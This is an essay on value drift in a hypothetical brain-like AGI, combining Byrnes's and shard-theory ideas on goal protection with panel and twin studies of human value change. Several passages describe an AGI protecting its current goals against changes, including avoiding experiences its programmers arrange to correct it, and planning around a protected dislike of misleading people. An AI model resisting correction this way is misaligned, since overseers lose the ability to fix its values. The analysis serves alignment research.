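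Protecting one desire can also fail because the rest of the system plans around it. A reader of *Perils* imagined a man whose quickest route to work goes through a passage that smells terrible, so he wears a mask. He dislikes the smell as much as ever, but the dislike no longer affects which way he walks. Similarly, an AGI with a protected dislike of misleading people might find a way to mislead them that didn't trigger the dislike. The reader thought a desire about the whole future would be safer, because it would count against any plan to get around it.

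### Byrnes's two dilemmas

In the *Notes* (July 2026), Byrnes describes two related dilemmas he had been stuck on. One concerns an AGI's immediate reactions to things as good or bad, honest or dishonest. Suppose some system gives the AGI correct labels for these. If the AGI keeps updating its reactions from the labels, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what its designers meant. If it stops updating them, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and what it learned earlier will no longer mean the same thing.

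The other dilemma is whether to lock in some present values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If none are locked in, nobody can work out what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge. But locking in values rules out moral progress and makes the system brittle when those changes come.

Byrnes found all of these options unacceptable. He would reject a plan because it kept updating, switch to one that stopped, and then reject that too, so he felt that no good solution existed. He then noticed that the same dilemmas would apply to the future of human society even if nobody could ever build an AGI. He decided he had to be more open to at least one of the options.

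He now leans toward continued updating over locking in present values, mainly because people already live this way. He also hopes to postpone some of the difficulty. His preferred AGI would study the dangers of advanced AI and discuss them with people, but not act on its own, so it could work on the problem before new technology transformed the world. He thinks this would help only partly, because an AGI could change its concepts drastically just by thinking hard about philosophy. He expects that the AGI could use foresight to preserve the values important to it.

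The comparison with people is only somewhat reassuring. Human values change in billions of people with different experiences, so other people usually resist one person's bad values, but a single very powerful AGI might meet no resistance. Byrnes points out that such an AGI could at least plan ahead, whereas human culture drifts with little planning. But planning ahead would help an AGI preserve bad values just as well as good ones.

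Byrnes also now thinks he was wrong to associate halted updating with kindness. The story about Omega had led him to assume that a machine that stopped adjusting its reactions would naturally be less ruthless. But someone refuses to destroy the aliens' planet because the reward function responds to the belief that the aliens are suffering. Pausing the updates can preserve a reaction like this, but it can't create one. On its own, Byrnes writes, halted updating produces "things like phobias and risk aversion".

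Blocking updates should make some reactions last longer under any reward function. Whether those reactions are compassionate, fearful or concerned only with solar cells depends on the machine's drives and on what it had learned before the block.

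## How a learner's own choices shape its later values

Rewards shape a learner's desires only through its experiences, and its desires help determine what it experiences. A woman who likes being admired might go into politics, where admiration is a large part of the reward. After a few years of this reward, she may want admiration more and care less about the quieter pleasures she gave up.

This loop corrects some mistakes much better than others. Suppose a man moves to a new town and spends Tuesday evenings either with a running club or at choir, whichever he values more that week. He starts by valuing both at 0.5. Running always gives him a reward of 0.5. Choir would normally give him 0.8, but his first rehearsal goes badly and gives him 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, his value for choir falls to 0.45, so he goes running the next week and every week after that. Two normal rehearsals would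 have raised his value for choir to about 0.52, above his value for running.

Now suppose choir is normally dull, with a reward of 0.2, but the first rehearsal is wonderful and gives him 1. His value for choir rises to 0.55, so he goes back. Two dull rehearsals lower it to 0.48, and he stops going. Following his desires lets him discover that he has overrated an activity, but if he underrates one, he stays away and doesn't find out.

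People often escape this trap by accident. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that people move, change jobs and fall in love, and so try many ways of living at least briefly, which he calls "shaking the jar". He thinks they eventually discover what suits them, even if their childhood kept them from finding it earlier. If the man tried the less favored activity one week in 20, he would get his two rehearsals in about 40 weeks. A commenter replied that the range of possible experiences is so large that a lifetime may be too short to get from one part of it to another.

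### Values as many separate influences

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory (2022) bases its account of values on this loop. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as shards, which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When a man tells a joke and his friend smiles, for example, the man gets a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it. He becomes more likely to think of jokes, or of meeting his friend, in similar situations.

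David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), explains how a shard grows. A baby moving at random gets a lollipop onto his tongue. The reward strengthens whatever brain activity came just before it, including activity that responds to a bright red disk. The next time he sees a red disk, he is more likely to reach for it. If crying brings a lollipop into view, crying and reaching can join into a longer sequence. The shard now operates in more situations and leads to more lollipops, which strengthen it further.

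Byrnes's critic rates every thought with one value function, whereas shard theory describes many influences, called shards, that are active at different times. Udell uses shard theory to explain a man who avoids bars for weeks and then drinks heavily. The man's other values keep him away from reminders of alcohol, but once he sees one, his drinking shard becomes active and controls what he does. A single critic could produce the same behavior by rating the thought of a drink more highly when a bar is in view, so cases like this don't favor either account.

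Udell thought shard theory would probably fail, but that its competitors had little support either. The theory doesn't explain well why people get better with age at learning from mistakes they made long ago, and critics have objected that it neglects the heritability of human values. The loop between choices and values doesn't depend on shards, though, because it requires only a learner that acts on its desires and updates them from the results.

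Turner defines value drift as a substantial change, caused by reward, in the "balance of power" among the shards that are active in everyday situations. In his simplest example, cocaine gives such a large reward that it creates a very strong shard, which is active in unusually many situations. The definition also covers changes in which a person neither gains nor loses a desire. For example, a father may love his work and his children as he always has, but now choose work on most evenings.

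Turner's definition of value drift doesn't cover every lasting change in what a system seeks. One reader pointed out to him that a system's values can drift without any reward, because its concepts change. The definition is also restricted to everyday situations, so it leaves out cases where someone's behavior with absolute power would change completely but their ordinary weeks would stay the same. For an AGI, that might be the most important kind of change. Turner doesn't assume that drift is bad, and he gives anger management classes as an example of drift that people can welcome.

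### Alice and Rick

In Turner's main example, an atheist called Alice is dating a religious man called Rick. Time with Rick is rewarding, so Alice comes to want him to be happy and to like her. Her world model predicts that converting would achieve both. But she would reject an open plan to change her beliefs for his sake, because it would conflict with her other values. According to Turner, the shards concerned with Rick therefore favor a plan whose purpose stays hidden. Alice finds herself thinking that going to church would be respectful and might be interesting, and that she can always leave if she notices it persuading her. She goes, and the visits are rewarding. Her values drift as a religious shard grows, and eventually she converts.

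A reader objected that shards have no world models of their own. If the prediction that churchgoing will lead to conversion can affect Alice's wish to please Rick, it can also affect her atheism. Her atheism should then count against "going to church out of respect" as heavily as against converting openly. Turner replied that some planning is unconscious, so a prediction that one shard uses may not be available to all the others. This is compatible with Udell's overview, in which shards can share what they detect or keep it separate. But Turner admitted that he was confused about how the concealment would work.

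Another reader suggested that Alice's brain puts together a decision from the thoughts that appeal to her, with no hidden plan. The thought of sitting close to Rick in church appeals to her and the thought of converting doesn't, so she goes to church, enjoys being there with him, and starts to value what she finds there.

The two explanations predict different behavior. If part of Alice's brain is aiming at conversion, she should prefer church to other equally pleasant ways of spending time with Rick. If not, she would be just as likely to take up tennis with him, and she converts only because he happens to spend his Sundays in church. Nobody has tested this on couples, but the explanation without a hidden plan requires fewer assumptions. It is also more worrying, because looking for bad intentions would not detect this kind of drift.

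### Why an agent might protect its goals

If Alice had foreseen her conversion, she might have stayed at home. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system still pursues it in the future. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine whose only goal is paperclips and which considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It judges each option by how many paperclips would result, so it keeps its present goal.

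Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put this argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that an agent's ability to change itself is harmless only if the agent foresees what the change will do and judges the future by its present goals.

Suppose the solar-cell AGI can spend a month at a wind-turbine laboratory. It would produce 5 extra cell designs there, but would come back wanting to design turbines. Over the next ten years, it will produce 100 cell designs if it doesn't go, or the 5 cell designs and then 200 turbine designs if it does.

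| How the AGI judges its options | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goals, foreseeing the change | 100 | 5 |
| By its present goals, without foreseeing the change | 100 | 105 |
| By whatever goals it has at each time | 100 | 205 |

Only the first method makes it stay. That method adds up V₀(sₜ), the value of the world at each time t according to the agent's current goals. The last method adds up Vₜ(sₜ), the value according to the goals the agent will have at time t, which would give the agent a reason to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve.

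Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to judge plans by its present desires, even if its programmers have often changed its reward function in the past (*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, 2025). The AGI would therefore try to protect what it currently wants, but might not care about protecting the reward function that created those desires.

People sometimes protect their desires by avoiding experiences that could change them. Byrnes has never smoked a cigarette because he doesn't want to get addicted. *Perils* calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". In a similar example from Udell, someone turns down a place at a top law school because a career in corporate law would probably strengthen a selfish streak. The man who gave up choir also missed an experience that would have changed him, but by accident.

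An AGI could do the same with experiences that its programmers arranged to correct it. Whether this is good depends on whether its present desires are the ones the programmers intended. It might also interfere with its own learning more directly than people can.

### When the argument applies

The argument for goal protection applies mainly to desires about the distant future. Byrnes imagines a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is several years into a disarmament project. He turns down a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is, because the project would suffer. A man who just wants an ice cream has no such reason to care what he will want next month. Byrnes thinks an AGI would need desires about the future to be effective, so he treats goal protection as a very strong default for it.

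The agent also has to foresee the change and be able to prevent it. Alice did not foresee her change. A teenager may foresee that middle age will change his politics and still be unable to do much about it.

Even an agent that meets these conditions may have a reason to replace its goal, because doing so can serve the original goal. In the paper with the paperclip machine, a more powerful AI orders the machine to care about ecosystems, and the machine obeys because obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that an agent might adopt a goal of always honoring contracts, so that others will make deals with it.

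The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the argument itself. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. In their view, an agent fails at a goal only if it has that goal and doesn't take the means to achieve it. An agent that drops a goal on Monday and does nothing about it on Tuesday hasn't failed at any goal it has on Tuesday.

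A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing to do something necessary to get one. This seems right, since pressing the button is no different in principle from buying enough paint for the second day.

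The dispute matters less for predicting what a machine would do. Southan accepts, in a short restatement of the argument, that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. A planner that searches for ways to get more solar cells would also find that keeping this goal helps, whether or not ignoring that would be irrational.

### People who welcome change

Humans are the obvious counterexample. They resist some changes, and Byrnes mentions radical teenagers who tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. But people often look back on decades of changing desires and feel that they have become wiser. Cynics reply that people would approve of whatever they had become, since those who grew more religious and those who lost their faith are both glad of the change. People may also be making the best of something they couldn't prevent.

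The cynics are right that approval in hindsight is poor evidence, since people are judging the change by their changed values. Their argument is weaker against people who welcome a change in advance. A student who goes to university hoping that it will change her, without knowing how, is a better counterexample than a man who signs up for anger management, because he already wants to be calmer.

Byrnes thinks people are open to change because of an innate drive for approval, which he calls Approval Reward. This drive responds even to imagined approval. He thinks people mostly *want* to want whatever would impress their friends and the people they admire, so changing feels good if those people admire growth and open-mindedness. One reader of his essay reported deliberately replacing this imagined audience with a fictional character, and then feeling proud of selfish acts that had never made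 them proud before.

A machine without such a drive would have no separate standard for judging its desires. It would approve of wanting solar cells because wanting them leads to solar cells. If Byrnes is right, human openness to change depends on human drives, while goal protection would arise under almost any drives that produced long-term desires. His explanation is plausible but untested. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggested another explanation, that people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. A much more capable planner would think of it, so this explanation also implies that human openness is a poor guide to machines.

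### Changes an agent would miss

An agent can protect its values only if it notices they are at risk. It would probably notice a sudden change, or one with a known cause, such as an addictive drug or a new reward function. Slow change is harder to detect. A desire that loses 1 percent of its strength each month has only about 30 percent left after ten years, although no single month's loss looks alarming. An AGI that kept good records could compare itself with its past self, which most people do badly.

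Records would help less with desires that rarely affect behavior. If a machine never has a chance to take power, its records won't show that it has become more willing to do so. Records would help least when a concept such as flourishing changes meaning, because they would still list the same goal. Side effects are also easy to miss, because the agent chooses an activity for one reason and the activity changes its desires in another way, as Alice's churchgoing did.

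An agent that notices drift late may not reverse it. Suppose the solar-cell AGI discovers from its records that it used to care much more about safety. It would judge this discovery by its present goals, which give safety little weight. The argument for goal protection applies only to the goals an agent has now, so it gives the agent no reason to restore earlier ones.

### Does the loop entrench desires or spread them?

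Shard theory suggests that desires become entrenched because each shard leads to more of the rewards that strengthen it. But under the temporal difference rule, the man's love of running never rises above 0.5, no matter how often he runs. On this account, his desire is secure mainly because he never tries choir again. Skill can widen the gap between familiar and new activities. Someone who learned the violin as a child enjoys playing it, while an adult beginner needs years of practice before it becomes fun.

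People also persist with goals for reasons that have little to do with reward. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly report that people become strongly attached to goals they have chosen. They argue that this attachment can be useful because it saves mental effort, protects the goal from distractions, and keeps people motivated when there is no immediate reward. An AGI with long projects would face similar problems, so its designers might make it stubborn on purpose.

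But acting on a desire also exposes the learner to new things, some of which it comes to value. Alice's wish to please Rick led her to hymns, sermons and a new group of friends. The original desire can stay strong while the learner comes to value whatever regularly accompanies it. If the new desires then lead Alice to other experiences, her values may end up far from where they started, even though she never acted against her wishes.

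Both effects should occur under any innate drives, and which one is stronger would depend partly on how much control the learner has over its surroundings. People can't choose most of what happens to them, and illness, job loss and other people's plans keep forcing them into new situations. An AGI that chose its own projects and working conditions could avoid much of this, so its desires would probably become more entrenched than a person's. A strong curiosity drive would counteract this by making untried things attractive before they had brought any other reward.

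## How human values change from childhood to old age

Humans are the only learners of this kind whose values researchers have followed for decades. Most of the evidence comes from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions every few years.

Many of these studies use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten basic values in a circle so that neighbors are compatible and opposites conflict. Researchers often combine them into four groups. Openness to change, which covers independence and excitement, lies opposite conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement, the wish for power and achievement, lies opposite self-transcendence, or concern for other people and for nature. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues found in four longitudinal studies that people who come to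 care more about one value also tend to come to care slightly more about its neighbors and less about its opposites.

These ratings are an imperfect guide to learned desires, since people may say they value something they rarely pursue.

### Noise that looks like change

Rank-order stability is how well people keep their places relative to each other over time. Researchers measure it with a correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the old order doesn't predict the new one. Mean-level change is a shift in the group's average. Between the ages of eight and ten, all the children in a class grow, but the tallest child usually remains the tallest, so their height has high rank-order stability and a large mean-level change. If half the people in a town become more religious and the other half less, the average can stay the same while the order changes a lot.

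An unreliable questionnaire can make stable people look changeable. Its reliability is the correlation it would give between two occasions if nobody had changed. If it is equally reliable both times, then:

observed correlation = reliability × true stability

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6, a group whose values hadn't changed at all in ten years would show a correlation of only 0.6 between its old and new scores. Real questionnaires do have measurement error. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite studies in which value ratings correlated at 0.75 after six weeks, too short a time for most people to have acquired new values.

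Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. The average rank-order correlation was 0.44 between the first and last interviews and 0.53 between neighboring interviews, which were one to three years apart. Much of the apparent change over 12 years may therefore be measurement error. If nobody's values changed between neighboring interviews, the reliability was 0.53, and true stability over 12 years was 0.44 / 0.53, or about 0.83. Some people's values probably did change between those interviews, so 0.83 is an upper limit.

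Some of the noise is real but temporary change. In *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller (2026) analyzed ratings from 31,981 people in the United States over more than 13 years. The importance people gave to conformity, power, achievement and benevolence (care for people close to you) rose and fell twice a year, so a person's answer can depend partly on the month of the interview.

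Random noise distorts how individuals rank but mostly cancels out in a large group's average. Mean-level changes are therefore easier to trust, though averaging hides changes in people whose values move in opposite directions.

### Children and adolescents

Children's values become more stable as they get older. In *Middle childhood development in personal values*, Daniel, Misgav and Chomsky measured the values of 298 children four times, a year apart, starting at about age seven, and found that rank-order stability rose with age.

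Children's average values change quickly at this stage. In *Children’s personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, the average self-enhancement score fell from −0.38 to −0.79, or about 0.6 standard deviations, over four measurements in the early years of elementary school. Younger children may understand the questions less well, so some of the drop could be a change in how they answer.

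Some value changes reverse with age. Summarizing earlier longitudinal work, Leijen and colleagues report that self-transcendence and openness become more important in middle childhood, while self-enhancement and conservation become less important. In early adolescence, self-enhancement starts to rise and openness keeps rising. Puberty changes people's drives at about this time, so learning isn't the only possible cause.

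Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, surveyed 465 high-school students, three-quarters of them boys, four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Power over others and concern for nature became more important relative to the other values, while benevolence, excitement, pleasure and public image became less important. Power and concern for nature oddly rose together despite lying on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, perhaps because different students moved in different directions.

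Values settle further in the twenties. An earlier study by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people from age 20 to 28. The average rank-order correlation was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

### Adults

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 adults aged 25 to 75 for three years. Their priorities were highly stable, except that the stability of women's conservation values peaked at age 50 and then declined. Older people cared more about conservation and self-transcendence, and less about self-enhancement and openness, than younger people did.

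A difference between old and young people surveyed at the same time doesn't prove that anyone changed, because the older generation may always have been more conservative. The Dutch panel suggests that the difference comes partly from generation and partly from people changing. The generations differed from the start, and the youngest, who were in their teens and twenties in 2008, also changed the most. For them, the fitted importance of excitement fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale over 12 years. The oldest generation hardly changed.

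This analysis included only people who took part in every survey, and their values may be unusually stable. Smallenbroek and Stanciu therefore analyzed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the same panel, including those who dropped out or joined late. The two researchers also found that individuals' values changed, and that they changed more in younger adults. Universalism, which they measured by the importance of peace, freedom and equality, became more important relative to other values throughout adult life.

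The longest studies of values come from Germany. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 242 peace activists and sympathizers over 18 years, and 7,833 people from a national survey over 26 years. The table shows the change in each value's average score, divided by the standard deviation at the start. The national survey figures are for people without higher education.

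| Values | Peace activists, age 28 to 46 | National survey, age 21 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| Self-transcendence | +0.19 | +0.31 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.15 | −0.73 |
| Openness to change | 0 (after a dip in their thirties) | −0.73 |

The larger changes in the national survey may partly reflect its questions. It measured openness by the importance of traveling and fulfilling one's potential, and conservation by the importance of a happy relationship and having children. A man who has already traveled widely might rate travel as less important at 45 without having become less adventurous. Only 22 percent of the participants provided data covering all 26 years, so the curve mostly joins shorter records from different people.

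Rank-order stability rose with age in the national survey. For conservation, the correlation was 0.46 between the ages of 21 and 23 and 0.72 between 42 and 46, even though the second interval was twice as long. But among the activists the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.54, so stability doesn't always increase.

Research on personality traits, such as sociability and conscientiousness, shows a similar pattern in far more data. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis by Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues, combined studies of 178,503 people for rank-order stability and 242,542 for mean-level change. Rank-order stability increased through early life and leveled off in young adulthood, with little evidence of a further increase after age 25. On average, people also became more emotionally stable throughout life. But such averages vary between datasets. Replication Index's *Open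 SOEP No Significant Personality Change Over 12 Years* (2019) separated lasting from passing differences in a large German survey and found little change in personality between 2005 and 2017.

### Do adults change their minds for good?

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer in 2008 that abortion should be illegal, and in 2010 that it should be legal. She may have changed her mind for good, or she may return to her old view by 2012. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) introduces a test to distinguish these possibilities, using three interviews two years apart.

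In their active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, so changes last:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

In their settled dispositions model, each answer is a temporary departure from a fixed personal baseline U:

yₜ = U + vₜ

Here yₜ is the answer at interview t, and vₜ is whatever affected it that time. If changes last, the second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first adds nothing. If people return to a baseline, the first two answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated how much weight each deserves:

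expected y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

The constant α is a starting level, and β measures how predictable the third answer is overall. The important number is φ (phi), which is 0.5 if people return to a baseline and approaches 1 if changes last.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large US survey, using data from 2006 to 2014. For 75 questions, about 40 percent, they found no evidence of lasting change. For most of the rest, the evidence was weak. On whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If these changes were all temporary or mistaken, about 129 people should have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The difference of about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, is the evidence of lasting change. This share was below 1 percent for most questions and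 never above 5 percent.

One exception was gay rights, where answers changed lastingly while politicians were changing their positions. Changes in public behavior also tended to last, perhaps because, like Alice's churchgoing, they bring new friends who encourage a person to continue. Confidence in the executive branch of government had the highest φ, but only in the panel during which the president changed. That isn't necessarily value drift, because a voter may want the same things from a president as before but trust the new one less.

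Age made a consistent difference on 22 questions, and younger people usually showed more lasting change. The evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30 for political ideology and trust in other people. But older people changed more on eight questions, including whether aging parents should live with their children. They may not have had to think about such questions when they were young.

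Noise weakens this test because it pulls φ toward 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. Suppose everyone's true opinion shifts permanently every two years, in a random direction and typically by 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose also that noise accounts for a third of the variation in answers at the first interview. Then φ would be only about 0.57, even though every true change lasts. Over ten years, a typical person's true opinion would move by about 0.7 standard deviations. Most of the questions had a φ between 0.5 and 0.6, so the results don't rule out slow drift in many people.

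The replies mostly concern how much lasting change there is. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, compared the models using all three answers instead of just predicting the last. Of 536 combinations of question and panel, 71 percent favored settled dispositions and 16 percent favored updating. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home favored updating in every panel.

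Philipp Lersch replied in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) that four years is too short. He used panels lasting up to 36 years in five countries and a model that allowed each person's answers to follow a steady trend. This model fit best for 297 of 428 questions, while the settled model fit best for 112. Lersch concluded that people change lastingly throughout life, though the changes are small compared with the differences between people.

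*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, divides the systematic variation in answers to 609 questions into stable differences between people and steady change within them. Across the questions, change accounted for a median of 9 percent of that variation and never more than 26 percent.

This share of variance sounds small, but it can understate change. If every person moved steadily by one standard deviation over a long series of interviews, the share would be only about 8 percent. It can also overstate change, because a trend line fitted to each person's answers picks up some noise. Edelmann and colleagues put the average change in Lersch's data at only 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. That fits with their 9 percent only if people moving in opposite directions largely canceled out, or if much of the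 9 percent is noise. The evidence supports real but mostly slow change in adults, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Moving, becoming a parent and being persuaded

The review *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, which covers 25 samples of adults, found moderate to high rank-order stability in values even through potentially life-changing transitions. The changes it found were small and rarely went in the direction that theories predicted.

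People may change their values little after a life transition because they chose one that already suited them. In 2014 Anat Bardi and colleagues published studies of new police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who moved to Britain. In each group, people's values fit their new lives early on. The migrants' lives had changed more, and their values adapted more clearly to the new setting.

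Even after migration, some value change can be temporary. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues found that Ingrian Finns who moved from Russia to Finland cared more about security and universalism after the move, and less about power and achievement. A follow-up, *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* (2013), found that some of these changes had later reversed. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* found a similar pattern. Power and pleasure became more important to the astronauts and then less so during the missions, while benevolence fell and then recovered.

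Parenthood may have longer-lasting effects because the new situation continues. Lönnqvist and colleagues found in 2018 that new mothers shifted toward conservation values. Education can also have a modest effect. Edelmann and colleagues cite a study in which a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences shifted people's moral relativism by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with having no degree.

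Their own results suggest that college graduates change their views less afterwards. On more than 80 percent of the US questions, change within people accounted for a smaller share of the variation among graduates than among non-graduates. They suggest that college settles people's views, but people with settled views may also be more likely to finish college.

Researchers have also changed values on purpose. In 2014 Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv reported three experiments with 142 students, some of whom did exercises designed to convince them that helping others is important. These students then gave benevolence more importance than a control group did, and the increase lasted at least four weeks. In one experiment they were also more willing to volunteer. This is good evidence that a short intervention can change a value, but the follow-up was far too short to show that the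 change would last for years.

### Do people foresee their own changes?

A learner can protect its goals only against changes it expects. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people underestimate how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes, asking some how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. For example, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago perform today. The researchers called this the "end of history illusion".

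The comparison may exaggerate the error. People can misremember their past selves and so overstate how much they have changed. The researchers checked the personality results against a US panel that measured the same people about ten years apart, and actual change again exceeded predicted change. But they counted any difference between two scores, in either direction, as change. With a reliability of 0.7, two scores from someone who hadn't changed would differ by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. Predicting future answers in the same sitting adds much less of this noise.

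Predicting no change can also be sensible for someone who expects to change. If a woman thinks she is equally likely to become one point more sociable or one point less, her best single guess is her present score. To show that she is overconfident, researchers would have to ask how far from that guess she might end up. The results on concerts avoid the problem of noisy questionnaires, but they concern musical taste, which may change more easily than moral values.

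### What a forecaster would expect

Suppose a 30-year-old rates a value one standard deviation above average. The Dutch correlation of 0.44 over 12 years implies that at 42 she will rate it about 0.44 standard deviations above average. Most of this expected fall comes from noise in the first rating, not from a change in her values. Averaging several of her past ratings would therefore give a better prediction than using only the latest one.

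A stability of 0.83, after correcting for noise, implies that a typical person's position relative to others moves by about 0.6 standard deviations in 12 years. The shifts that people share are smaller, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations per decade in the German national survey, toward family and concern for others and away from travel, self-fulfillment and personal success. The forecaster could therefore estimate how far a person is likely to move, but would often get the direction wrong.

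People's values change fastest in childhood and adolescence, still change noticeably in their twenties, and usually change more slowly after that. A sudden change in someone's forties is more likely to fade than to last, unless something in their life keeps supporting it, such as living in a new country, raising a child or belonging to a congregation.

The forecast covers only how important people say a value is, which is all the questionnaires measure. A woman who rates equality 6 out of 7 in both 2008 and 2019 counts as stable, even if she was thinking only of her fellow citizens in 2008 and also of animals in 2019.

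## How far human value change predicts a machine with different drives

Predicting an AGI's value drift from human value change assumes that the AGI would share whatever causes the change in people. The cause could be the learning architecture, which a brain-like AGI would share. It could also be the innate drives, which it might not, or the circumstances of a human life, such as growing up in a family, having a body and expecting to die.

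In the German survey, security and family became more important to people between 21 and 45. Brain architecture could explain this, because a learner comes to value whatever regularly accompanies a reward, and many of these people spent their days with children. But the drives behind parenting may make children rewarding, and a mortgage and aging parents would make most people care more about security. Everyone in the survey had a human brain, drives and life, so more data of the same kind wouldn't show how much each contributed.

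Comparing people with each other can't show what having a childhood does to values, because everyone has had one. Happiness researchers have a similar problem. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Worldwide Well-Being* that twin studies within single countries leave out the differences in average happiness between countries. If everyone in a country benefits equally from a good health service, comparing its citizens with each other won't reveal the effect.

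To separate the causes of value change, one has to vary while the others stay the same. Experiments on artificial learners such as o3 help because their drives aren't human. Drives also vary among people, since they change at puberty and probably differ somewhat from person to person because of genes.

### Puberty

Adolescents' drives change along with their values, so the rapid change in their values may not mean that every young learner goes through a turbulent period. In a discussion of the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller's essay *The heritability of human values* (2022), Byrnes says that the innate reward function differs between stages of life because the body develops, such as when sex drive rises at puberty.

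Suppose a boy gets a reward of 0.2 from a party when he is eleven, and his value for parties has settled at 0.2. By fourteen, the same kind of party gives him a reward of 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, his value for parties will rise to about 0.53 after ten more of them. It rises because the reward has changed, while his learning rule has stayed the same. In a machine with fixed drives, the reward would still be 0.2, and so would the value.

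Teenagers' circumstances change at the same age as their hormones. They move to bigger schools, spend more time away from their parents and start to think about work. The students Vecchione and colleagues studied came to care more about power. A stronger drive for status could explain this, but so could approaching an age at which people can gain power. The students also came to care more about nature, which is harder to attribute to hormones.

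Researchers could make some progress by comparing classmates of the same age who are at different stages of puberty, although adults and other teenagers may treat early developers differently. For now, the adolescent shift is poor evidence about a machine whose drives stay fixed. It is more relevant to a machine whose programmers edit its reward function after years of learning, since that machine would also have old values and new drives.

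### What twin studies measure

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences between people. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have nearly the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest method uses three formulas:

heritability = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

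shared environment = 2r_fraternal − r_identical

everything else = 1 − r_identical

Here r is the correlation between twins for the trait. The first formula doubles the difference because fraternal twins share half of the relevant genes. "Shared environment" means everything other than genes that makes children raised together more alike. If identical twins correlate at 0.45 on the importance of tradition, and fraternal twins at 0.25, heritability is 0.40, shared environment accounts for 0.05, and 0.55 is left over.

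The remaining 0.55 includes luck, private experience and measurement error. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, measurement error accounts for 0.30 of the 0.55.

A 2015 analysis by Polderman and colleagues combined twin studies of almost 18,000 traits. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review, reports that average heritability was 0.49 and that shared environment accounted for 0.17 of the variation. These figures depend somewhat on the method. For cognitive traits, simple formulas gave 0.55 for heritability and 0.10 for shared environment, while a fuller statistical model gave 0.47 and 0.18.

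Values show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found significant heritabilities, from 24.5 to 85.7 percent, and generally weaker effects of shared environment. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins and estimated that genes accounted for 29 percent of the variation in self-transcendence, 31 percent in conservation and 47 percent in self-enhancement.

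Children may share their parents' values without having learned them from their parents. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, analyzed 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 together with their parents. The similarity between parents' and children's values was mainly genetic, and most of the variation in values came from influences that family members didn't share.

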